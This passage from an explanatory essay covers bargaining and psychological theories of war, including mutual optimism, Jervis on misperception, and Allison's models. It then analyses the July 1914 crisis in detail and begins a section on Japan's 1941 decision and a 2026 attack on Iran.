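The simplest of these theories is mutual optimism, the idea that states fight because both expect to do well. Suppose A and B each think they have a 0.7 chance of winning a province worth 100, and war costs each of them 10. Each expects 0.7 × 100 − 10 = 60 from fighting, so each wants at least 60 from a settlement, and no division of the province can give both of them that much. In general, no deal exists when the two sides' estimates of their own chances sum to more than one plus their combined costs as a fraction of the prize (here, 1.4 > 1.2).

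A little optimism doesn't prevent a deal. If each side put its chance of winning at 0.55, each would want only 45, leaving 10 to spare. But a deal can fail even when one side expects to lose. If A puts its chance at 0.4 and B puts its own at 0.85, the estimates sum to 1.25, which is too high for a deal.

Two states may each be reasonably optimistic about winning a war if their optimism rests on private information, such as knowledge of their own troops' quality. Fey and Ramsay (2007), in *Mutual Optimism and War*, argue that rational leaders should not keep this optimism, because an opponent's willingness to fight is evidence of its strength.

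They illustrate this with a bet on dice. Alice and Bob each roll a die and see only their own number. They can then bet on who rolled higher, but only if both agree, and each pays a small fee to take part. At first sight, Alice should bet if she has a 4, 5 or 6. But if Bob reasons the same way, he bets only with a 4 or more, so the best Alice can do with a 4 is tie. Both should therefore stop betting on 4s. Then a 5 can do no better than tie, so they should stop betting on 5s too. That leaves only 6s, which always tie, and a tie loses both players the fee, so they never bet. In the same way, a general with excellent reports on his own army should ask why the enemy is still willing to fight him, and become less confident.

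This result assumes that war happens only if both sides stand firm, and that either side can choose a settlement procedure instead. Slantchev and Tarar, in *Mutual Optimism as a Rationalist Explanation of War*, object that this lets a state impose peace on an opponent who would rather fight. They prefer the usual kind of model, such as the earlier one in which A makes a demand without knowing whether B is resolute or reluctant.

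Suppose A is now unsure whether B's army is strong, with a 0.6 chance of winning, or weak, with a 0.2 chance. A can offer B 50 of the province's 100, which even a strong B would accept, or 10, which only a weak B would accept. The low offer leaves A with 90 if B is weak, but leads to a war worth 30 to A if B is strong. A does better on average with the low offer if it thinks the probability that B is strong is less than two-thirds. Slantchev and Tarar call A optimistic when it is confident enough to make the low offer, and B optimistic when it is strong. By that definition, war occurs exactly when both sides are optimistic.

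But the estimates in such a war may not rule out a deal. Suppose A thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that B is strong. A puts its chance of winning at 0.56, and a strong B puts its own at 0.6. These sum to 1.16, less than 1.2, so both sides would prefer an offer of 50 to war. A makes the low offer anyway because it hopes to keep 90. If A thought the chance that B was strong was only 30 per cent, it would put its chance of winning at 0.68. The estimates would then sum to 1.28, and no deal would be possible. *Mutual Optimism and Choosing to Fight* (Fey and Ramsay, 2011) concludes that when either side can start a war, war and mutual optimism can each occur without the other. Much of this disagreement is about how to define optimism.

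For someone trying to prevent a war, it matters more whether a leader's optimism responds to evidence. A leader who is confident because of private information should become less so when the other side mobilises, but one who is confident because of national pride or wishful thinking may not. As Slantchev and Tarar point out, he may think the enemy can't see its own weakness, in which case he would infer nothing about its strength from its willingness to fight.

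### Misreading the opponent

The political scientist Robert Jervis did much to bring the psychology of such mistakes into the study of war, most fully in his 1976 book *Perception and Misperception in International Politics*. An earlier paper, *Hypotheses on Misperception* (Jervis 1968), starts by observing that leaders tend to fit new evidence to what they already believe. Jervis cites an experiment in which psychologists showed participants some playing cards with the suits in the wrong colours. Participants took longer to recognise these cards than normal ones, and sometimes mistook them for normal ones.

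Jervis thought this habit could be rational. Evidence about another state's intentions is nearly always ambiguous, and some of it is meant to deceive. A government that changed its mind with every report could not have a policy. Churchill was right about Hitler, but according to Jervis he was no more open to contrary evidence than the appeasers were.

The habit is more dangerous when leaders forget that the same evidence can support a different view. In 1940, the British and Norwegians detected German ships moving towards Norway. They expected the Germans to try to break through the British blockade into the Atlantic, and the ships' course seemed to confirm this. But the course was equally consistent with an invasion of Norway, which Germany then carried out.

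Jervis thought that leaders more often overestimate another state's hostility than underestimate it. Leaders also tend to see its actions as more coordinated than they are. In the late 1880s, American and German agents in Samoa behaved provocatively while their governments were trying to settle a dispute over the islands. Each government tended to assume that the other side's agents were following orders, and so became more suspicious. Governments make such mistakes partly because they know about their own muddles and disobedient officials, but see only the results of their rival's.

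Leaders also find it hard to see how their defensive moves look to other states. In 1950, as American troops advanced towards the Yalu River, on China's border with North Korea, Secretary of State Dean Acheson said that China would not intervene because it understood that the United States was no threat to it. *War and Misperception* (Jervis, 1988) says that when China did intervene, American leaders thought the only explanation was implacable hostility, and did not consider that their own advance might have frightened China.

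These errors weaken the signals that bargaining models rely on, because even a sincere threat that a bluffer would be unlikely to make can fail if the other side is looking for something else. Shortly before the Spanish-American War of 1898, President McKinley gave what he thought was a strong warning that the United States would intervene in Cuba unless Spain made major concessions. Spanish officials were more worried about American aid to the Cuban rebels, so they studied what he said about that and passed quickly over the warning.

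Leaders may also misjudge their chances because they dislike their alternatives. Jervis suggests that a government may exaggerate its chance of winning now if it believes that diplomacy has failed and that its military position will get worse, because victory would offer a way out. People also take larger risks to avoid a loss than to make a gain. Given a choice between a certain loss of $10 and a 20 per cent chance of losing $55, most people gamble, although they lose $11 on average by doing so. A leader who has just suffered a setback may take a similar risk to reverse it. In a crisis, both sides can feel that they are losing, because each compares its position with a different starting point.

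### The spiral model and the deterrence model

When one state arms to protect itself, its neighbours may become less safe. They arm in response, and the first state ends up no safer than before. This is the security dilemma, and it can arise even when every government understands the others perfectly. A state may know that its neighbour is peaceful today but still worry about what a future government will do with a larger army.

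In the spiral model, two states whose differences could be settled each wrongly think the other is hostile. Each arms or makes threats, assumes the other knows its intentions are defensive, and therefore sees any response as proof of aggression. Course notes on MIT OpenCourseWare (2018) use "spiral model" only for conflicts of this kind, and "security dilemma" for those that result from real competition for security. The distinction matters in practice because reassurance about intentions can correct a mistake but may not be enough when the weapons themselves are a danger.

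In the deterrence model, by contrast, an aggressive state underestimates how willing others are to fight, perhaps because it takes their concessions for weakness. The two models imply opposite policies, and the right policy for one kind of opponent can make the other kind more dangerous.

| Policy | If the opponent wants to expand | If the opponent is afraid |
|---|---|---|
| Threats and more arms | May deter it | May frighten it into arming or attacking |
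| Concessions and reassurance | May encourage it to demand more | May calm it |

Jervis argued that people who disagree about which model to apply mostly disagree about what a particular opponent wants. During the Cold War, someone who thought the Soviet Union was expansionist would recommend firmness, and someone who thought it was frightened would recommend conciliation. He advised governments that were unsure of an opponent's aims to combine threats with reassurance, so that misjudging them would not lead to disaster. He admitted that neither leaders nor scholars had worked out how to do this well.

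A government could settle the question if it could listen to its opponent's private discussions. Jervis cites the historian R. W. Seton-Watson, who thought Disraeli's cabinet would have lost its exaggerated fear of Russia if it could have read the Tsar's telegrams to his ambassador in London. But if the Tsar had known the British were reading them, he could have used them to deceive the cabinet, which would then have had less reason to believe them.

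Rising hostility is not enough to show that a spiral caused a war. One historian of the Seven Years' War claimed that nobody wanted it, and that Britain and France had turned a minor dispute into a major war by responding to each other's moves. Blainey replied that they were fighting for control of North America from the beginning, and that the first clashes were small because each side expected to win easily. If he is right, the conflict existed before the fighting escalated, and better communication might only have revealed it sooner.

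### How organisations narrow the choice

Even a leader who understands the opponent has to act through a government. In 1962, the United States discovered Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba and blockaded the island. Allison (1968), in *Conceptual Models and the Cuban Missile Crisis*, explained the crisis in three ways. His first model treats each government as a single person choosing the best way to achieve their goals. His organisational model treats government action as the output of large organisations following established routines, and his political model treats it as the result of bargaining among officials.

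Bureaucratic momentum first affects which options leaders have. An army can't invent a large operation overnight, so in a crisis it offers roughly what it has already planned and rehearsed. A leader who wants a limited operation may find that the only plan ready for use is much larger. During the Cuban missile crisis in 1962, some of Kennedy's advisers wanted a small air strike on the missiles alone. By Allison's account, the Air Force instead prepared a much larger attack and would not promise that a small one would destroy all the missiles.

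Leaders also depend on organisations for information. Officials approved a spy flight over western Cuba about ten days before a plane photographed the missile sites. Allison attributes much of the delay to a dispute between the Central Intelligence Agency and the Air Force over which should fly. The people or software that summarise reports for leaders also influence what they know, because leaders cannot easily ask about something the summary leaves out.

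Routines can also mislead the other side. Soviet crews did not conceal the missile sites in Cuba, and LibreTexts' *Model II The Organizational Process Model* attributes this to their following the same procedures as at home. An American who assumed that Soviet leaders had planned every detail might have wondered why they wanted the missiles to be seen.

Military schedules force early decisions. Suppose an army needs ten days to prepare and its government wants to be ready to fight in two weeks. The army has to start preparing by the fourth day, even if talks are still going on. The opponent sees troops moving and starts its own preparations, so the talks continue while both sides get ready for war. Changing part of the plan may be difficult, because each unit needs transport and supplies at a particular time. The mobilisation plans of 1914 are the best-known example.

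The political model helps to explain why officials with doubts don't stop the plan, and how a government can move closer to war even if none of them wants it. A general, a finance minister and an ambassador see different dangers in the plan because they have different jobs. They also have other business and need the support of colleagues, so they may save their objections for issues that matter more to their departments, or accept a compromise that none of them would have chosen alone. Meanwhile, as more people work on the plan or defend it in public, cancelling it would waste more work and embarrass more people.

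Leaders can become attached to a plan in the same way. Jervis describes how they come to see a policy they have worked for as morally right and politically necessary, and then persuade themselves that the opponent will give way. By then, even an accurate warning from their own officials may not change their minds.

### Belief in the offensive

Military beliefs can further shorten the time available. *The Cult of the Offensive* (Van Evera, 1984) argues that before the First World War, European soldiers and civilians wrongly believed that attackers had the advantage. Machine guns, barbed wire and railways had made defence much stronger.

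The French general Ferdinand Foch claimed to prove mathematically that better guns helped the attacker. If 2,000 men attacked 1,000 and everyone fired once a minute, the attackers would fire 1,000 more bullets a minute than the defenders. If everyone fired ten times a minute, the difference would be 10,000. But the attackers would still fire only twice as many bullets as the defenders, and Foch ignored that attackers have to cross open ground while defenders can fire from trenches.

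Van Evera argues that when attackers have the advantage, a small change in the balance of forces makes a large difference to how much territory an army can take or hold, so a few days' lead in mobilising becomes more valuable. How much a state gains by moving first depends on how secretly it can prepare, how much its preparations would change the balance of forces, and how much territory that change would let it take or defend. If any of these is zero, the state has no reason to hurry.

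The same advantage for attackers adds to the pressure for preventive war, because states have more to fear from a temporary weakness and more to gain by acting on a temporary strength. It also leaves less time for diplomacy, since a government that thinks it will lose a province if it mobilises three days late cannot spend a week exchanging proposals. Van Evera adds that states keep tighter political and military secrecy when they think attackers have the advantage. Secrecy makes it harder for each side to judge the other's strength, and so makes mutual optimism more likely.

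These pressures depend on what leaders believe, even if they are wrong. If both governments wrongly think that attacking first would greatly improve their chances, they may be as unable to settle as if they were right. Correcting the belief could make a deal possible again without changing any weapons. Jervis doubts that this would have been enough in 1914, because Germany's fear that waiting would weaken it came only partly from its belief that attacking had the advantage.

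### Objections and evidence

The main objection to Allison's account is that leaders can override routines. In 1962 Kennedy chose his own advisers and decided on a blockade, although many of them had at first wanted an air strike. Presidents also appoint department heads and can order them to write new plans. Momentum should therefore matter most when a crisis moves quickly or leaders do not ask what their plans involve. To show that momentum mattered in a particular war, a historian would need evidence that a leader wanted something his organisations could not supply, or that they did something other than what he had ordered.

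*Rethinking Allison's Models* (Bendor and Hammond, 1992) examined the internal logic of Allison's three models and concluded that all of them needed substantial reformulation. Bernstein's *Understanding Decisionmaking, U.S. Foreign Policy, and the Cuban Missile Crisis* argued that the revised 1999 edition of Allison's book still did not explain the crisis. A historian who can choose freely among strategy, routine and office politics will find an explanation for almost any decision, so the models are more useful when they rule something out in advance.

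"Misperception" is even easier to find after the event. The losing side in a war has usually made mistakes, but a state may sensibly fight with a poor chance of winning if the concessions demanded of it are nearly as bad as defeat. One outcome is also weak evidence of whether a judgement of probability was sound, because something with a one-in-ten chance will sometimes happen. Jervis warns against judging leaders only by whether they turned out to be right. In the 1930s, Robert Vansittart, the senior official at the British Foreign Office, correctly predicted that Hitler would rearm as fast as possible to overturn the existing order, but it is not clear that he had better evidence than those who disagreed.

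More accurate beliefs do not always lead to peace, as Britain's growing determination in 1939 showed. Jervis thinks that if Britain and France had understood Hitler, they would have fought him earlier, when they had the advantage. Scholars also know little about how accurately friendly states see each other. Jervis suspects that their good relations come more from routine and limits on what they can do than from accurate perception. If friendly states misread each other as often as enemies do, misperception alone cannot explain why some states fight.

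Private records from before a war can help distinguish between these explanations. If optimism came from private information, each side's confidence should have rested on facts the other lacked, and fallen when the other revealed its strength. If it came from misperception, people who saw the same reports should have interpreted them to fit their earlier beliefs and stayed confident despite contrary evidence. If organisations were responsible, officials' views should have varied by department, and the options given to leaders should have closely resembled existing plans.

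Yarhi-Milo makes the more specific prediction that political leaders and intelligence agencies will rely on different signs of an adversary's intentions. In her account, leaders often judge by their own theories and expectations, while the interests and practices of intelligence organisations shape which signs their analysts notice. A historian could test this by comparing what each group wrote about the same opponent in the same month, before either knew whether there would be a war.

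## The crisis of July 1914

On 28 June 1914 Gavrilo Princip, a Bosnian Serb, shot dead Archduke Franz Ferdinand, the heir to the Austro-Hungarian throne, in Sarajevo. Austria-Hungary blamed its small neighbour Serbia and decided to punish it. Russia supported Serbia and was allied with France, Germany was allied with Austria-Hungary, and Britain had friendly understandings with France and Russia. Within six weeks all of them were at war.

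Diplomats kept talking throughout the crisis, and several proposed ways out. Historians have argued ever since about why these proposals failed. In *New Light on 1914?* (2017), for example, Jervis, Trachtenberg and colleagues disagreed over whether Germany alone had wanted a general war.

### Germany's assurance and the ultimatum

Austria-Hungary ruled millions of South Slavs whom Serbian nationalists hoped to bring into a larger Serbia. In 1913 Serbia's finance minister told a French diplomat that war with Austria would be "a blessed hour". Austrian leaders wanted to end this threat by force, but they needed protection against Russia. On 5 and 6 July the German emperor, Wilhelm II, and his chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, promised to support Austria whatever it decided to do, an assurance now known as the "blank cheque".

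Austria had not yet told anyone what it would demand, so no settlement was on offer. Germany could have made its support depend on those demands, and it had held Austria back during the Balkan crises of 1912 and 1913. This time, according to a diary entry about the discussion on 5 July, German leaders agreed that Russia would stay out if Austria moved quickly.

Austria took until 23 July to deliver an ultimatum, and gave Serbia 48 hours to answer it. It required Serbia, among other things, to suppress anti-Austrian propaganda and let Austrian officials take part in the murder inquiry on Serbian soil. The Serbian reply was conciliatory in tone and flatly refused only the Austrian role in the inquiry. The American historian Bernadotte Schmitt thought that Serbia had accepted most of the demands, but Christopher Clark, author of *The Sleepwalkers* (2012), thinks the reply conceded far less than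 it seemed to. Austria broke off relations at once, declared war on 28 July and began bombarding Belgrade the next day (Herwig, 2011).

Austria's leaders had wanted Serbia to refuse, though they were not especially confident of winning. General Conrad, the army's chief of staff, said after the assassination that war would have been a game with some chance of success in 1912 or 1913 but was now a sheer gamble. He still thought it better to fight than to let an ancient monarchy perish without honour.

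### Grey's proposals and the "Halt in Belgrade"

On 26 July the British foreign secretary, Sir Edward Grey, proposed that the ambassadors of Britain, France, Germany and Italy meet in London to find a solution. Germany refused to bring its ally Austria before what it saw as a European court. It still hoped to "localise" the conflict, which meant letting Austria defeat Serbia while everyone else stayed out.

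The Russian foreign minister, Sergei Sazonov, also sounded willing to compromise. He told the German ambassador that the powers should build a "golden bridge" for Austria, and that there must be a way to teach Serbia a lesson while sparing its sovereign rights. But around the same time, he cabled his ambassador in Paris that Russia would reject any pressure for moderation. The historian Marc Trachtenberg thinks it is still unclear what Sazonov would have offered, and is astonished at how little thought any government gave to the terms of a settlement.

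On the morning of 28 July, Kaiser Wilhelm read Serbia's reply and decided that it removed every reason for war. He suggested that Austria occupy Belgrade, just across the border, and hold it until Serbia carried out its promises. This "Halt in Belgrade" would have given Austria a visible success and left Serbia intact. His chancellor, Bethmann Hollweg, passed the idea to Vienna only that night, after Austria had declared war. Bethmann left out Wilhelm's view that there was no longer a reason to fight, and warned the German ambassador not to give the impression that Germany wanted to hold Austria back.

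Grey made a similar offer on 29 July. He said that if Austria accepted mediation, he could get it every possible satisfaction, and Serbia would be punished with Russia's consent. He added that Britain would probably intervene if a continental war broke out. At three o'clock the next morning, Bethmann finally put real pressure on Vienna. He told the Austrians to accept a negotiated solution, because Germany would not let them ignore its advice and drag it into a world war.

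But on 30 July the chief of the German General Staff, Helmuth von Moltke, urged Austria to mobilise against Russia at once, so Vienna was getting contradictory advice from Berlin. The next day the Austrian foreign minister told his colleagues that merely occupying Belgrade would achieve nothing, even if Russia agreed to it. He expected Serbia to return to its old policy once the troops left.

Grey went further on 31 July. He was ready to tell France and Russia that if they rejected a reasonable German proposal, Britain would have nothing more to do with the consequences. Luigi Albertini, the Italian author of a standard history of the crisis, admired this move but thought Grey should have made it six or seven days earlier. By the time Grey acted, Germany had learned that Russia was mobilising its whole army.

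### Partial or general mobilisation

Russia had begun to prepare for war well before that. On 24 and 25 July its government decided to support Serbia and to start secret measures that would speed up any later mobilisation. On 29 July it announced a partial mobilisation, against Austria only. Sazonov hoped this would frighten Austria without threatening Germany.

Russia's generals disliked the plan for partial mobilisation. They had prepared properly only for general mobilisation, and feared that a partial one would disrupt it if Russia needed it later. Tsar Nicholas II wanted to make only a limited threat, which his army was not organised to do. He approved general mobilisation on the evening of 29 July, cancelled it after a telegram from Wilhelm, and gave way to Sazonov and the generals the following afternoon.

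General mobilisation was so dangerous because of the Schlieffen plan, Germany's scheme for fighting France and Russia at once. Russia was large and had relatively few railways, so its army needed weeks to assemble. Germany planned to use those weeks to defeat France with most of its army, leaving the eastern border thinly defended, and then turn against Russia. If Russia completed its preparations first, Germany would have to divide its forces, and the plan would fail. Russia's army could mobilise and then wait, as Sazonov assured the German ambassador it would, but Germany would have to give up its only plan for winning if it waited too.

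News of Russia's general mobilization reached Berlin on the morning of 31 July. Germany demanded that Russia stop mobilizing, got no satisfactory answer, and declared war on 1 August.

### Wilhelm, Moltke and Britain's entry

That afternoon the German ambassador in London suggested in a telegram that Britain might stay neutral, and might even keep France neutral, if Germany did not attack France. Wilhelm was delighted and told Moltke to send the whole army east. Moltke answered that this was impossible. He said his staff had spent a year planning how to move more than a million men west by rail, and if they improvised a move east, the army would reach the Russian border as a disorderly crowd without supplies. In 1913 the General Staff had stopped updating its separate plan for a war in the east.

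Wilhelm insisted on halting the troops who were about to enter Luxembourg. Late that night he learned that the ambassador had misunderstood Grey and that there was no such offer, so he let Moltke go ahead. After the war, the former head of the army's railway section argued that he could have turned the army round.

Wilhelm had already accepted war with Russia when this exchange took place, so it does not prove that military planning caused the war, although it is often cited as proof. He and Moltke were arguing about whether to attack France as well, which would greatly affect how far the war spread. Germany declared war on France on 3 August and invaded Belgium the next day. Britain, a guarantor of Belgium's neutrality, then declared war on Germany. Trachtenberg thinks Britain would probably have stayed out if Germany had attacked neither France nor Belgium, so the German plan helped create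 the coalition that Germany most needed to avoid.

### Misjudged resolve

German leaders misjudged Russia. On 18 July Gottfried von Jagow, the head of the German foreign office, wrote to his ambassador in London that Russia was not yet ready to fight and that the conflict could probably stay local. A Bavarian diplomat reported the same day that one of Jagow's senior officials was counting on the Russians to bluff. Germany was in the position of a state that demands a lot because it thinks its opponent is probably reluctant to fight.

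Bethmann's telegram of 30 July shows that he changed his mind in response to new evidence. Trachtenberg attributes the change to Russia's partial mobilisation, which Bethmann had just heard about. Other historians give more weight to Grey's warning, which reached Berlin the same evening, within hours of the news from Russia. The timing makes it hard to know which persuaded him, but in either case he had underestimated how willing others were to fight.

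An earlier British warning might not have kept the peace. Grey could not have given a firm one in the middle of July, because the British cabinet was divided and undecided, so there was no secret decision for Germany to discover. Moltke did not need a warning to expect Britain to fight. On the night of 30 July he told his adjutant that this would become a world war and that Britain would join in, and according to the adjutant's private account he wept as he said it.

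Russia's preparations convinced Bethmann that Russia was serious, and so made him interested in a settlement for the first time. But they also used up the time that the Schlieffen plan depended on, and suggested that Russia was so hostile that Germany might have to fight it later anyway, on worse terms. Trachtenberg thinks that hardly anyone in Berlin would have been negotiating without the military threat, and he therefore rejects the idea that soldiers interrupted a diplomatic process that was working.

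### Fear of Russia's growth

Russia was expanding its army and railways, and expected to finish by about 1917. In 1914 Moltke told Jagow that Germany was still more or less a match for its enemies, but that he did not know how it would cope in two or three years. Bethmann admitted in 1918 that "in a certain sense it was a preventive war", and said the soldiers had told him that Germany could still fight without being defeated, but would no longer be able to in two years.

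Germany was partly responsible for the decline. The historian Niall Ferguson calculates that it was spending only 3.5 per cent of its national income on defence just before the war. He argues that it could have afforded more, but that its political system made it unable to raise the money.

The diplomacy of July 1914 never addressed the problem this explanation identifies. Fearon asks of every preventive war why the rising state did not make enough concessions to satisfy its rival. The July proposals all concerned how far Austria could punish Serbia, and none offered Germany any limit on Russian power. If Moltke's fear of Russia's growing power was the main cause, an Austrian halt in Belgrade would only have postponed the war, perhaps until the next Balkan crisis.

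But fear of Russia alone cannot explain the timing of the war. In *Why 1914 but Not Before?*, Levy and Mulligan (2021) point out that crises in 1905, 1908–9, 1911 and 1912–13 did not lead to a great-power war, despite similar conditions. Slowly changing causes cannot account for the difference, so Levy and Mulligan look at more recent changes, including those in the distribution of power and the alliances in the Balkans.

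Historians also disagree about how much the fear influenced German policy, and whether it was reasonable. Hew Strachan and Thomas Otte deny that Bethmann was thinking of preventive war at all, but this is hard to reconcile with what he said in 1918. Stephen Schuker objects that German leaders had no intelligence showing that a rearmed Russia would turn on them. Their fears do not look unreasonable to Jervis.

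French soldiers also said it was a good time to fight. General Castelnau, the second most senior officer in the French army, told a Russian attaché in 1912 that he would like a war, and in late July 1914 he advised his government that there would never be a better strategic opportunity. On 6 August President Poincaré wrote that the worst outcome would be for Germany to accept an American offer of mediation. Trachtenberg concludes that Germany's preventive thinking cannot make it mainly responsible for the war if its rivals were thinking the same way.

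The political scientist Dale Copeland replies that wanting a war is different from preferring to fight now because one thinks war is coming anyway. He argues that France and Russia would have preferred to keep the existing peace, which was making them stronger, but believed Germany had ruled that out. Poincaré's remark does little to settle this, since he made it after the war had started. Castelnau's earlier remarks are better evidence of a wish for war, but he did not decide French policy.

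### The pressure of timetables

Barbara Tuchman made the best-known case for blaming the timetables in *The Guns of August* (1962). In her account, heads of state were appalled at what was coming and tried to back away, but military schedules forced them to go on. The belief in the offensive that Van Evera described would explain why the schedules were so tight. He adds that Europeans expected wars to be short, and quotes Bethmann's expectation of a "brief storm".

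On 28 July Moltke wrote to Bethmann that Germany's military position was getting worse daily and that the consequences could be disastrous if its opponents went on preparing at their leisure. The historian Ulrich Trumpener showed in 1976 that German intelligence had quite good information about Russia's secret measures, so whatever else Moltke wanted, he was responding to real preparations.

However, political leaders understood the danger that the mobilisation schedules created and chose to accept it. About a week before Russia mobilised, Bethmann said that Germany could hardly go on talking if Russia did so, because Germany would have to strike immediately to have any chance of winning. The Russians knew this too. A Russian document from November 1912 recommended clever negotiations to lull the enemy while the army got ready, and on 30 July 1914 the French advised Russia to claim that it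 was slowing its preparations while continuing them. The schedules explain why so little time was left after 30 July, but they do not explain why leaders wasted most of the month before.

The evidence for a widespread belief in a short war has also weakened. Moltke predicted in 1905 that a war against France alone would be a "long and tedious struggle" that would exhaust Germany even if it won. Stig Förster, a German military historian, found that some prewar General Staff studies concluded that surrounding and destroying the French army was impossible. Lieber, in *The New History of World War I*, concludes more broadly that German leaders expected a long and bloody war, chose it to dominate Europe, and neither lost control of events nor attacked for fear that their enemies would move first. This directly challenges Van Evera, and Snyder and Lieber (2008) continued the argument in the same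 journal in *Defensive Realism and the "New" History of World War I*.

Moltke's pessimism is strong evidence that he did not expect an easy victory. It is weaker evidence that time pressure did not influence him, because a general who expects a long war may be even more anxious to keep his opening advantage.

### A war that Germany chose

The German historian Fritz Fischer argued in two books, published in 1961 and 1969, that Germany's leaders chose war deliberately. He dated the decision to a "War Council" in December 1912, when Moltke told the emperor that war was unavoidable and that the sooner it came the better. In his account, they then used the murder in Sarajevo as their opportunity, and delayed their own mobilisation only so that Russia would look like the aggressor. Fischer and his followers quoted diaries from the last days of the crisis. One admiral wrote that the mood was brilliant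 and that the government had done very well to make Germany appear the victim of an attack. A Bavarian general described beaming faces and handshakes in the corridors of the war ministry.

Trachtenberg checked some of Fischer's most important documents and found that they did not support his argument. Fischer quoted Bethmann as telling Prussian ministers on 30 July that Russia did not want war and that Austria had forced it to mobilise. This looked like an admission that Russia's general mobilisation was harmless. But the Germans did not hear about the general mobilisation until the next morning, so Bethmann was repeating Sazonov's defence of the partial one. Fischer also presented Jagow's letter of 18 July as an argument for fighting Russia while it was weak, although Jagow had argued that Russia's weakness would keep it out of the war.

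Other documents suggest that the leaders were far from delighted. At the same meeting, Bethmann said that all the governments, including Russia's, and the great majority of peoples were peaceable, but that they had lost control. Moltke, who had pressed for war for years, predicted on 28 July that it would destroy the civilisation of almost all Europe for decades. Schuker thinks Trachtenberg exaggerates Fischer's faults and that most of Fischer's readings stand up well. Fischer retreated on one point when he denied in 1988 that he had ever claimed the War Council planned the war.

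Fischer's conclusion could still be true despite the careless quotation, and Copeland defends a version of it on other grounds. He argues that German elites wanted war because they feared Russia's rise, not, as Fischer claimed, to escape their problems at home. In his view, by 1914 Germany preferred a continental war to any settlement, even one that let Austria crush Serbia. He uses this to explain why Germany encouraged Austria in 1914 after restraining it in 1912 and 1913, and why it declared war on Russia on 1 August when a negotiated solution was still possible.

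The Schlieffen plan is a simpler answer to Copeland's question about 1 August, since waiting would have ruined the plan. His question about the change after 1913 is harder to answer, though Germany might have become more willing to risk a general war without wanting one. Bethmann's telegram of 30 July also counts against Copeland's argument. A chancellor who wanted a continental war had no need to tell Germany's only important ally to negotiate, unless he was already thinking about how the correspondence would look when published.

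Clark spreads responsibility more widely. He relies heavily on Serbian, Russian and French sources, such as a letter of 26 July in which the Serbian minister in Russia called the crisis a "splendid opportunity" to unite all Serbs. He argues that Russia's preparations of 24 and 25 July greatly increased the danger of a general war, and that Russia could take such risks only because France supported it. Trachtenberg agrees with much of this, but notes that Clark ignores Bethmann's telegram of 30 July. He also notes that Clark overlooks Sazonov's talk of a golden bridge when he claims that Russia never accepted Austria's right to act against Serbia.

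### Where historians agree

Almost no historian now believes that Germany decided on war in December 1912, and few still think that its leaders started a war to hold off socialism at home. Historians widely agree that Germany and Austria knowingly risked a European war and were very slow to consider a compromise. Herwig finds that decision-makers in all the powers recognised the dangers of what they were doing. The idea that they stumbled into war without noticing has therefore lost much support, although "inadvertent" could still describe leaders who ran a risk they understood and hoped to escape.

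Scholars still disagree about whether Germany would have accepted a reasonable settlement, and how much Russia and France contributed by backing Serbia. One reviewer wrote in 2014 that Fischer's thesis was "almost dead", but Schuker and Copeland show that much of it survives. Jervis doubts that scholars will ever reach a lasting consensus, and says they still cannot tell leaders what should have been done to avoid this war.

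The settlement most likely to have avoided war was some version of the halt in Belgrade, between 28 and 31 July. Wilhelm and Grey both had the idea, and Grey was available to mediate. But Germany would have had to threaten to withdraw its support from Austria, and Russia would have had to accept the punishment of a country it had promised to protect. Neither had done so when Russia mobilised. Levy, who has studied the choices open to leaders in the crisis, concludes that war was already likely when Franz Ferdinand died, and that leaders' options, always limited, narrowed as the crisis went on. There was probably a real chance to avoid war, but it lasted a few days at most.

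### Why one case fits so many theories

Levy and Vasquez, in *The Outbreak of the First World War*, quote the historian Paul Kennedy's remark that there is enough data on the war to support any strategist's hypothesis. This is partly because there are so many documents, but also because several governments made separate decisions, and soldiers and civilians within each often wanted different things. A theory can therefore be right about one decision-maker and still explain only part of the war. Bethmann misjudged Russia, Moltke feared its growth, and the tsar had an army that could not do what he first asked of it.

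The importance of each cause also depends on what would have happened without it. Goertz and Levy, in *Causal explanation, necessary conditions, and case studies*, give the example of a house that blows up when a smoker lights a match during a gas leak. Both the match and the gas were necessary, but people blame the leak, because the smoker has lit thousands of matches safely. On an oil rig, where gas is often present, they would blame the match. Historians who think another Balkan crisis would soon have started the war anyway treat the assassination as the match in the house. The political scientist Richard Ned Lebow argues instead that the assassination changed the situation in Vienna and Berlin in six ways, all of them probably necessary for war, and that Europe was primed for war for only a couple of years. If he is right, crises that could have started the war were rare, and without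 the assassination the danger might have passed.

The documents from July 1914 cannot settle this, because it depends on how many other crises would have been dangerous enough. They can refute claims about what a particular person believed. Moltke's letters, for example, show that he did not expect a quick and easy victory. The documents can also show that a cause operated at least once, as when Russia's preparations changed Bethmann's mind. Finding out how often such preparations lead to a settlement instead of a war requires studying other crises, including those that ended peacefully.

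## Japan in 1941 and the attack on Iran in 2026

Some German leaders in 1914 wanted to fight before Russia grew stronger, but historians cannot show that this fear was decisive. A similar fear appears much more clearly in the records of Japan's decision to attack the United States in 1941, and American and Israeli officials cited it as a reason for attacking Iran on 28 February 2026. In both 1941 and 2026, the two sides had been negotiating until shortly before the attack.

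### The oil embargo

Japan had been fighting in China since 1937. It bought about four-fifths of its oil from the United States, which was helping China. In July 1941 Japanese troops occupied southern Indochina, from which they could threaten British Malaya and the oilfields of the Dutch East Indies. President Roosevelt froze Japan's assets in the United States, and the British and the Dutch took similar steps. Historians disagree about whether Roosevelt meant to stop all oil sales. His order allowed for some sales, but Dean Acheson, then an assistant secretary of state, and his colleagues released none of the frozen money to pay for them.

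At the end of July, Admiral Nagano Osami, chief of the naval general staff, told the emperor that Japan had enough oil for two years, or for eighteen months if it fought. He thought Japan should strike soon, but he was not sure it would win.

On 6 September an imperial conference, a formal meeting before the emperor, agreed to complete preparations for war by late October. The government would decide to go to war if talks with the United States showed no prospect of success by early October. *Japan's Decision for War* (1967), Nobutaka Ike's translation of the records of these meetings, shows that Suzuki Teiichi, the head of the Cabinet Planning Board, expected the oil to run out by the following June or July. His estimate was about a year shorter than Nagano's, but both implied that Japan would soon be unable to fight.

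The prime minister, Prince Konoe Fumimaro, had meanwhile proposed to meet Roosevelt in person. He apparently hoped to agree to concessions abroad and get the emperor's approval before the army could object. The American ambassador in Tokyo urged Roosevelt to accept, but Cordell Hull, the secretary of state, wanted agreement on the main issues first. Hull had some reason to doubt Konoe, who had been prime minister when the war in China began. On 2 October the United States in effect declined the meeting. The army minister, Tojo Hideki, refused to withdraw troops from China. Konoe resigned on 16 October, and Tojo replaced him.

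### The forecasts

Tojo's government reconsidered the decision at the emperor's wish. On 5 November Suzuki presented a forecast of Japan's oil supply in a war in which it captured the Dutch oilfields. The forecast started from a stock of 8.4 million kilolitres and included domestic and synthetic production as well as captured oil.

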